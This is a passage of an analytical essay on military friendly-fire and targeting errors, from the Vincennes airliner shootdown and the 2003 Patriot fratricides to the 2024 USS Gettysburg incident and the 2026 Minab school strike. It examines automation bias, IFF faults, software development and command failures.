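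An investigator would need to know how crews handled helicopters in 1991, 1992 and 1993 to separate drift from bad design properly, because a practice that has drifted for three years can look much the same as one that was wrong from the first day. Most of the evidence describes April 1994. The board did interview earlier AWACS crew members for a supplement to its report, and its president did not change his opinion.

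Two officers served as airborne command element within about a week of each other. The first overheard F-15s going after the Iraqi aircraft and kept calling until they turned back. On 14 April the second overheard a similar conversation and said nothing. Practice had hardly had time to drift between the two flights, and if anything the director of operations had just strengthened the rule. The second officer testified that he had not thought the pilots were committed to attacking and had no idea they would act so quickly.

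## USS Vincennes, 1988, and the Patriot batteries, 2003: doubting good data and trusting bad data

The crews involved in the Black Hawk shootdown had only patchy information about the helicopters, but the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had accurate readings for the aircraft they misjudged on 3 July 1988. It was climbing, but they told their captain that it was descending towards the ship, and he shot it down. It was an Iranian airliner, and all 290 people aboard died. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers operating Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence system, trusted false readings, and their missiles killed two British airmen and one American.

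The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Aegis and Patriot can fire automatically in some settings, but a person can also make the final decision, as Captain Will Rogers did on the Vincennes.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Navy then reminded its captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on. Intelligence staff had warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and the air force.

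On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 Iranian time, the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team used the ship's data tapes to time what followed in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report.

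| Time | The airliner | In the ship's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Takes off, 47 nautical miles away | Radar detects it while the crew are fighting the gunboats |
| 10:20 | 40 miles away, climbing | Crew members hear a report of an F-14; radio warnings are under way |
| 10:21 | 28 miles away | The ship tells the task force commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns |
| 10:22 | 20 miles away, passing 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
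| 10:23 | About 15 miles away, still climbing | A crew member starts reporting that it is descending |
| 10:24 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | Two missiles hit it |

Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he had less than a minute for the final decision. He was also still directing the fight with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

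### One transponder reply and the word "F-14"

Transponders answer IFF queries in several modes. Airliners and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent a Mode III code throughout its flight and had no equipment for Mode II.

Soon after take-off, an operator on the Vincennes queried the aircraft with a device that picked up replies from a chosen distance. He had set it to the area around the airfield, and he had to move the setting by hand to follow the aircraft. At least once the device showed a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, and investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The code did not appear again, and the ship's main radar system showed only Mode III.

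The operator announced an F-14, and the crew labeled the aircraft that way in the system. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification. Rogers's staff then told the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. Less agreed that they could fire if the aircraft ignored a warning. His approval added a more senior person to the decision but no new evidence, because he was in Bahrain and relied on the ship's description.

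Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his comments on the Fogarty report that the label had made little difference. Without it, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, the more important mistake came before the flight. Task force guidance told ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", according to a less redacted copy of the Department of Defense file. General George Crist, who headed the US command for the region, ordered a correction after the shootdown. The guidance was a latent condition because it made every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas a suspect until someone cleared it.

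Rogers had other reasons for suspicion. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship, emitted no identifying radar signal, and did not answer the ship's warnings. But an airliner bound for Dubai would have looked the same in all four respects if its pilots were not listening to the emergency frequency or did not realise that the ship was calling them. Fogarty's team found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

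In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. Recent experience therefore also suggested to the crew that a challenged aircraft was very likely to be military. But a late airliner flying towards a gun battle could be challenged too, so the crew needed evidence that would distinguish it from a military aircraft.

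### Why nobody corrected the altitude

Altitude was one of the few readings that might have helped. Rogers received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer who coordinated information about air contacts began reporting over a voice circuit that it was descending. He had been using every gap on the circuit to remind the commanders of the aircraft while they fought the boats, and witnesses said he was yelling by the end. His own screen would have shown the aircraft climbing, and investigators could not explain his reports from the data on it. Three others in the room backed him up, but nobody established whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

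Rogers's senior air-warfare adviser sat next to him, at a console that showed the altitude, but passed on the petty officer's report without looking at the console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. This was close to what Swain and Guttmann call complete dependence, since the adviser could be right only if the petty officer was.

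Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer from the usual post to the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over the post. This gave Rogers quick access to his expert, but Crist thought it removed a second check on what the operators reported. The expert also had to brief the task force by radio on both the air and surface battles.

The equipment did not make checking easy. The senior officers' large screens could not show current altitude. The Navy had reserved the main voice circuit for a few coordinators, but many others had joined it, and the crew had to switch circuits when the sound deteriorated.

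Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the adviser's last report might have been "pivotal". Rogers had held his fire at 20 miles, and he decided to shoot within about 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, which fits Crist's view. But Rogers was also running out of distance in which to defend the ship, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

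Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject or misread whatever doesn't fit. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) gives another possible explanation, based on a Navy officer's later reconstruction. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked it as 4131. Aegis may have merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting the crew, then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have got the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. This would explain why several people made the same mistake, but it is unproven. Ding also mentions a simpler possibility, that somebody read the falling distance as a falling altitude.

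The wrong altitude then passed up the chain of command. The ship's crew told the task force that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own tapes contradicted this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe said in his first public account that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor. Fogarty's team found that it had been climbing and was inside the corridor.

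The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators faulted the adviser for not verifying what he told Rogers. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended against it and the defense secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe argued, correctly, that nobody in a battle can double-check every piece of data. But this check needed only a glance, and Crowe himself wanted advisers to confirm reports that changed a captain's understanding of the situation just before he fired.

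According to the Iran Chamber Society's unsigned account, *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of another ship, the Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and the gunboats, so its crew had fewer distractions. Some critics blame Rogers for creating part of the time pressure by pursuing the boats so aggressively.

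### Three Patriot incidents in 2003

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried it with IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

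The UK board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. It also found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just the kinds Iraq might have, and that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes.

The battery also lacked much of its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to hold fire. The soldiers had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms.

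| Date | What happened | Deaths | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado | 2 | The system took the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile |
| 25 March | A US F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot battery | 0 | The pilot took the battery for an enemy one after its radar locked on to him |
| 2 April | A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | 1 | The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |

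Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. After the F-16 incident, one pilot said he was glad nobody had been hurt and added that there was now one fewer radar to target them.

The batteries themselves may have produced the false missile in the third incident. Ding cites Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, who suggested as an "informed guess" that several Patriot radars following one aircraft at close quarters could produce false missile tracks. If he was right, this is an example of Sagan's redundancy problem, because the additional radars created an error they might have been expected to catch.

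In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, says that headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers from standby to ready, as a preparation. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. The staff had meant to keep a human in the loop, but after that order a person could only have stopped the launch, and nobody had time to do so.

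In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It noted that the coalition had about 60 Patriot units and flew some 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If there were two million such chances and the system made a fatal error in one of every million, it would shoot down two friendly aircraft on average. Patriot engaged only about nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A largely automatic system makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but in 2003 friendly aircraft were far more common in the sky than enemy missiles.

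The board also found that Patriot's IFF performed poorly. The problem had already appeared in training exercises, and the board members were puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### Automation bias in the two crews

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the Patriot crews to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction or classification, as the Patriot crews did.

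Army training taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Instructors drilled them in fixed routines and gave them little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents the system was only semi-automatic, and a soldier gave the confirmation it required to engage. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is, in practice, fully automatic.

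"Bias" may be too strong a word for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Automation bias is clearest when someone ignores better evidence, and this crew had very little. Their IFF check was consistent with the missile warning, and they had no access to the air picture that might have contradicted both. More scepticism might have made them wait, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. They needed the missing communications equipment at least as much as a different attitude to computers.

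The Vincennes crew believed one bad reading and neglected several good ones on their consoles, and both times they chose what they expected to see. The F-14 label started with a misleading reply on a machine, which the operator accepted at once and nobody checked again. The case is usually described as people ignoring a machine that was right, and Kahn and colleagues treat it as a bias against automation. That description fits the crew's handling of the altitude readings but doesn't explain the F-14 label. A general instruction to trust the system more, or less, would have corrected only one of these mistakes.

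Researchers have also measured automation bias in laboratories, where they can control what the operator knows. After both shootdowns, by contrast, investigators had to work out what each person had seen.

### How the Army and Navy used similar machines

Aegis and Patriot offer nearly the same settings. An operator can identify aircraft or let the system do it. The system can recommend a target and wait for approval, or fire on anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because the Navy and the Army chose to use them differently.

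| | Navy, with Aegis | Army, with Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred decision-maker | Trained sailors | The automatic system |
| Normal practice | Several qualified people help to identify an aircraft, even in automatic modes | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default |
| Training | A 1991 manual warned that IFF could malfunction | Routine drills taught crews to trust the system |
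| Failure discussed here | 290 deaths in 1988 | Three deaths in 2003 |

They conclude that neither approach prevents accidents and that an organisation should match its rules to what the system can do and what the mission requires. The comparison shows that a setting in a manual can determine how much a human approval is worth. It can't show which approach is safer, because the number of deaths mainly reflects the size of the aircraft and nobody has counted how often each service's crews caught a mistake. The two cases are also 15 years apart, and one involved a ship in a gun battle.

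Kahn and colleagues also overstate what Aegis did when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe explained that Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft and that its makers had never claimed it could. It recorded an ascending aircraft with a transponder code that both airliners and military aircraft used, and a person had to work out whether it was civilian or military.

The Navy's preference for human decisions was less cautious than it sounds. The same 1991 manual told sailors they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct IFF reply. A sailor who followed that rule would have endangered an airliner with a broken transponder, just as a computer would have.

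### Ding's explanation: mistakes made years before

Ding thinks all these accounts start too late. Perrow's theory and high-reliability research are both about systems already in use, whereas Ding looks at how the military bought and developed the software. Contractors often followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fixed the requirements before designing, building and then testing the system. Operators had little say until the tests, and by then the main design was too expensive to change.

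He argues that this causes accidents in three ways. Designers who seldom meet operators produce confusing displays. They also miss dangers that would be obvious to someone who uses the system in the field. When testers find a fault, it may remain because there is no money or time to fix it.

Ding's best evidence about Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed it. In the mid-1970s, Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment and expected operators to need this in combat. His managers refused. Without the indicator, a sailor in battle had to work out the trend by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours.

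The Navy had also tested Aegis under easy conditions. GAO auditors found that crews could often guess when a test target would appear and from which direction. Their report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but they had done the interviews before it, so hindsight could not have shaped what people said. Ding adds that the official investigation mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

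His account of Patriot relies heavily on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews for decades. Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway. After 2003, the laboratory began studying whether operators had been alert enough. The researchers eventually looked back over 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against blaming the operators too much.

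Patriot had also failed in the opposite direction in 1991, when a timing error stopped a battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

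### Does it beat the other two theories?

Ding argues, contrary to Perrow, that many of these faults could have been expected. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected this or included it in crew training. Pilots and operators knew about the IFF problems. If Aegis did change the airliner's track number, he thinks the designers should have foreseen the confusion and added an alert. He accepts that the false missile track in the F/A-18 shootdown looks much more like one of Perrow's unexpected interactions.

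He disagrees with high-reliability research and argues that better crews could not have done much. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute to decide, and their system had misclassified the aircraft. Designers had made the important choices before any crew could practise. He also cites the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its captain found the automated steering system hard to understand and often used a backup mode, which switched off some safeguards. High-reliability researchers tend to value experienced people who work around a bad procedure, but here the workaround added to the danger.

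Ding's example of success is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which built programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. This shows that close contact with users helps in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about accidents because, as Ding acknowledges, the operation lasted only 17 days and a failed flight plan is very different from a missile launch.

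His argument works well for the altitude display. Crowe did not discuss the waterfall process, but after visiting a mock-up of Aegis he also recommended looking at a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. A captain who was watching the gunboats might have noticed that word. But Jaffe was describing a dispute from nearly 50 years earlier, and Ding reports in a footnote that Jaffe's managers had reasonable objections. Display space was limited, more information could overload the crew, and the radar's vertical accuracy might have made the trend unreliable.

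Software development explains less about the rest of the Vincennes case. A better display would not have changed the guidance to treat every track from Iran as an enemy, or removed the gun battle. The waterfall process also doesn't explain why the Patriot battery's communications equipment was left behind or why the Tornado's transponder broke. Ding himself says that accidents have several causes, and important causes of these accidents arose in the weeks before them as well as in the decades before.

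The choice of cases also limits the conclusions, as it did in the Berkeley research on high reliability. Three accidents with waterfall software and one success without it cannot show how much the waterfall process raises the risk, because many other systems built with it had no such accident.

His theory also conflicts less with the other two than it first appears to. High-reliability researchers say that good organisations treat small failures as warnings. An army that learns in training that its IFF is unreliable, and still uses it in war, has not done so. Ding can say that high-reliability research misses the problem only if "the organisation" means the battery alone. Researchers who included the Army, its procurement officials and its contractors would recognise the problem immediately. Ding partly accepts this when he writes that poor development can prevent an organisation from becoming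 highly reliable, and can also produce the complex, tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army upgraded Patriot's software and changed its displays, but Ding found that the Army kept buying and developing such systems in much the same way.

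## USS Gettysburg, 2024: known faults that were not reported and a crew that did not object

The cruiser USS Gettysburg carries Aegis, the same combat system as the Vincennes. Early on 22 December 2024, its crew mistook two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets for enemy missiles and fired at them as the jets returned to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other narrowly missed. Everyone survived.

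The cruiser Gettysburg was helping to protect the carrier Truman in the Red Sea, where their strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts) was fighting the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen that had been attacking ships with missiles and drones. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises its findings as too little joint training, too little cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

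### Two missiles in about a minute

According to Marine Corps Times, the Gettysburg fired at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The jet it destroyed had been refuelling other aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the jet's crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was chasing a Houthi drone, until it turned towards them.

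The crew of the other jet, which had recently refueled from the tanker, saw the explosion and then a missile coming toward them. The pilot accelerated with his afterburners and briefly held off ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The cruiser's crew believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles, which were a real danger. The strike group shot down two such missiles and two drones during the Houthi attack, an official says in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

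### Months and weeks before

The strike group had fewer chances to train before deployment than it expected. Investigators found that this made it harder for the Gettysburg to work with the Truman's air wing, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that he would have liked the ships to practise together at sea for more than two days. The ships had worked through a list of exercises without time to find what didn't work and try another way.

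During the deployment, the Gettysburg and the Truman spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. The separation was greatest just before the shootdown, when the cruiser spent only 7 of 45 days with the strike group. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, a few days after the carrier. Keeping the ships apart so much was a poor arrangement because the Gettysburg ran the strike group's air defence, and its crew needed to know what the carrier's aircraft were doing.

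The cruiser also had trouble with IFF and Link 16, the two systems that should have marked those aircraft as friendly. Link 16 is a data network that ships and aircraft use to share information, including their positions. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* notes that a jet sends this information automatically, without its crew having to speak.

Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks. The IFF faults were intermittent. The display sometimes showed old data, left out replies in an encrypted mode, or failed to match its data with the ship's other tracking information. According to Business Insider, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to share and combine such information early in the deployment. The strike group did little about the IFF faults, perhaps because practical drift had made living with them normal.

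### The last evening

The Truman launched its strikes on Yemen around 5 p.m. The Gettysburg had not helped plan them. The air wing had prepared a briefing on air defence, but it did not reach every unit involved, and the strike group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it.

Link 16 then failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis hit back sooner than the Americans expected, and the strike group switched some of its strike jets to defending the ships. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, and he called his superiors to voice concern. It probably also made the original plan less accurate about which aircraft would still be flying later that night.

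As the jets came back, the Gettysburg was landing its own helicopter, and the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the shooting. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it was having radar trouble. The cruiser's crew therefore probably had less time than usual to follow the jets and see where they had come from.

Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information. People on the Gettysburg came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown". The F-15 pilots over Iraq in 1994 had made a similar mistake when they assumed that no friendly aircraft could be in the zone ahead of them. In both cases, friendly aircraft looked suspicious because people believed there were none in the area.

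### Why the watch team trusted a faulty system

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew track and engage targets, while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know the IFF system was faulty, and no one had properly reported its failures up the chain of command.

An intermittent fault is easy to miss at a change of shift, because the equipment may be working when the new operator sits down. It is also hard to recognise later, because an aircraft with no friendly reply beside it looks the same on the screen whether the aircraft did not send one or the ship failed to display it.

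A display fault changes what a missing IFF reply means, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ship tracks 900 friendly aircraft and 100 missiles. If IFF is working, it shows a friendly reply for 98% of the aircraft and none of the missiles. That leaves 118 objects with no reply, of which 18, or about 15%, are friendly. If the display fails to show replies half the time, 459 friendly aircraft have no reply, and about 82% of the objects with no reply are friendly. A missing reply is then a much weaker reason for suspicion, but a crew that has not heard about the fault will still treat it as a strong one.

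A short warning from the old shift would have been enough for the new shift to avoid this mistake. The new shift could then have looked for other evidence before treating a missing reply as a sign of danger. Investigators found that several pieces of information should have shown them the jets were friendly.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* says investigators criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. This criticism is fair for anyone who knew about the faults, but less fair for the operators who had just come on watch, since they had no particular reason to doubt their screens.

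A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board" on the Navy's ships. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, yet according to Business Insider the Gettysburg shootdown was the most serious friendly fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. The software fault therefore can't explain the shootdown by itself. The Gettysburg's crew also did not know about the fault and wrongly believed the jets had landed.

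### What "forceful backup" means

In the US Navy, forceful backup is the duty to challenge a mistake, including a superior's, and to keep challenging it until someone responds. For example, an operator who thinks an unknown contact might be a returning jet should say so and, if nobody answers, say it again and ask the captain to hold fire until someone has checked.

Stopping a shot is harder than stopping a landing on a carrier's flight deck, where a needless stop usually does little harm. If an operator delays a shot at a real cruise missile, the missile may hit the ship.

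The investigation found that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", though not necessarily that any one of them had all the information. Some knew the IFF system had been failing, and others could have known which jets had not yet landed. Each might have assumed that the cruiser's captain already knew what they knew, and people are unlikely to speak up about something they think everyone already knows.

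The strike group's staff got their first sign of trouble at 11:25, when the group's legal officer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on an object previously labeled as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was in charge of the staff's watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

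An order after two minutes instead of five would still have come too late to stop either launch, because the Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute. It could still have protected the third aircraft, since nobody knew at the time that the cruiser would not fire again. To prevent the first launch, someone would have had to object before there was any sign that the cruiser was shooting at its own side.

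The crew probably had different reasons for not objecting before and after the first missile. Operators who believe that their IFF works and that every friendly jet has landed need better information, because training them to be bolder would not give them a reason to object. Once someone has said "Stop shooting at us" on the radio, an officer who hears it has the information and needs to act on it. The Navy's phrase covers both failures, although they call for different remedies.

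Fatigue may have contributed to both. Investigators thought physiological and psychological factors might have made it harder for the sailors to understand what was happening, and Business Insider mentions fatigue as a possible cause.

After the shootdown, some of the aircrew shared accounts of it with squadron mates, outside the chain of command, and someone else posted the accounts on social media. The investigation found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another incident.

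### How much was the captain's fault?

Investigators blamed Hodges more than anyone else. They said he "had low situational awareness", meaning he did not know what was going on around his ship, and that his team "was unable to help him regain it". They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". But they also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the firing, and that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited what he could do.

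These findings are compatible, because a decision can be wrong even if other people should have stopped it. But investigators judged the decision against all the information available to the captain, which presumably included things that people on the ship knew but had not told him. That standard is difficult because a captain can meet it only by asking the right questions or by having a crew that volunteers the answers.

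The investigation partly addresses this by concluding that Hodges could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and his crew's proficiency, which would make him at fault for the condition of his ship as well as for the order to fire. That seems fair for the handover between shifts, since a captain can insist that each shift tells the next what is broken. It is less fair for the time away from the strike group or the faulty software on other ships, which no single captain could have fixed.

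More senior officers could have acted on those problems. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. Investigators also said that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the shot at the second jet. He had only about a minute between the launches to do so, so Wikoff's failure over the preceding weeks seems more important.

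The Truman's accidents during the rest of the deployment also make it hard to blame everything on Hodges, who did not command its crew. The carrier collided with a merchant ship in February 2025. In April a fighter rolled out of the hangar and into the sea after the carrier turned sharply without warning the sailors moving it. In May another fighter went into the sea when the arresting gear failed during landing. Investigators found that sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning and that the person responsible for checking it had probably not looked at it. The Berkeley researchers had admired how carefully carrier crews checked their arresting gear in the 1980s, but the Truman's crew were tired and short-staffed.

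The captain left the Gettysburg in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reported that the Navy relieved him of command, but in the Navy that phrase can also describe an ordinary handover. The Washington Times reported that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not show whether the Navy fired him. The Navy also withheld the names of everyone else involved and any punishments they received, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated the failures above the captain as seriously as his own.

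### What the Navy repaired

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. The admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units. The software work should help most, because it removes a fault that could have misled crews on many ships. But other equipment will fail, and crews coming on watch will still need to hear about it. The repairs also don't guarantee that a cruiser will spend enough time with its carrier, which depends on where fleet commanders send it.

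These measures apply to American ships, but in March 2026 the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait. US Central Command said at the time that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation.

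## The Minab school strike and the Chinese ship alarm, 2026: wrong information passing through a chain of approvals

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. An American military database had for years wrongly listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force.

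That spring, American forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. They called off the operation after officials looked at the evidence behind the report. No one seems to have checked the evidence about the school in the days before the strike.

### What is established about Minab

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in March and said a general from outside US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, would lead it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). A US official told CNN's Cohen that CENTCOM received the general's findings in April, according to the July story *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. By October, Hegseth's advisers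 were telling staff that the report would stay private until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still had not disclosed its conclusions.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. Officials have said for months that the report is nearly complete, but the Pentagon says publicly that the inquiry is continuing, so it might easily postpone the deadline by not completing the report.

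So far, most of the inside account comes from anonymous sources. The fullest version, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials directly involved in the inquiry and with more than two dozen other people. The officials may be telling the truth, but outsiders can't check their account against the documents, and some of them may prefer that the blame fall on a contractor or another office.

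| Date | What happened | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the military compound | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls and playground markings are visible from above | A satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the targeting database | Unnamed officials |
| Later | Staff review the building several times but leave the record unchanged | Press accounts of the inquiry |
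| Late February 2026 | Planning software recommends the site as a target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two American Tomahawks hit the school | UN investigators and unnamed officials |

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though there is little doubt that it was responsible. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school, according to the officials. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, linked the strike to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives, ABC Color reports. President Trump conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. He also suggested, without giving evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be AI-generated.

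### How many people died

Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). He counted 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. ABC Color also lists 120 pupils, and its breakdown adds up to 156 too, but it includes nine parents and no bus driver. About 400 children attended the school, so on these figures roughly 30% of them died.

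Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children. Iranian state media had earlier claimed 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in all. Fox News reported in March that Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180 deaths and that the US government had confirmed none of them. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available because it is itemised and lower than his government's earlier claims, although he is an official of a country at war.

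### The UN finding and the American response

In September, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the mission examined the school strike and another strike the same month that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The mission's 18-page report is not binding, but prosecutors could eventually use it in an international court.

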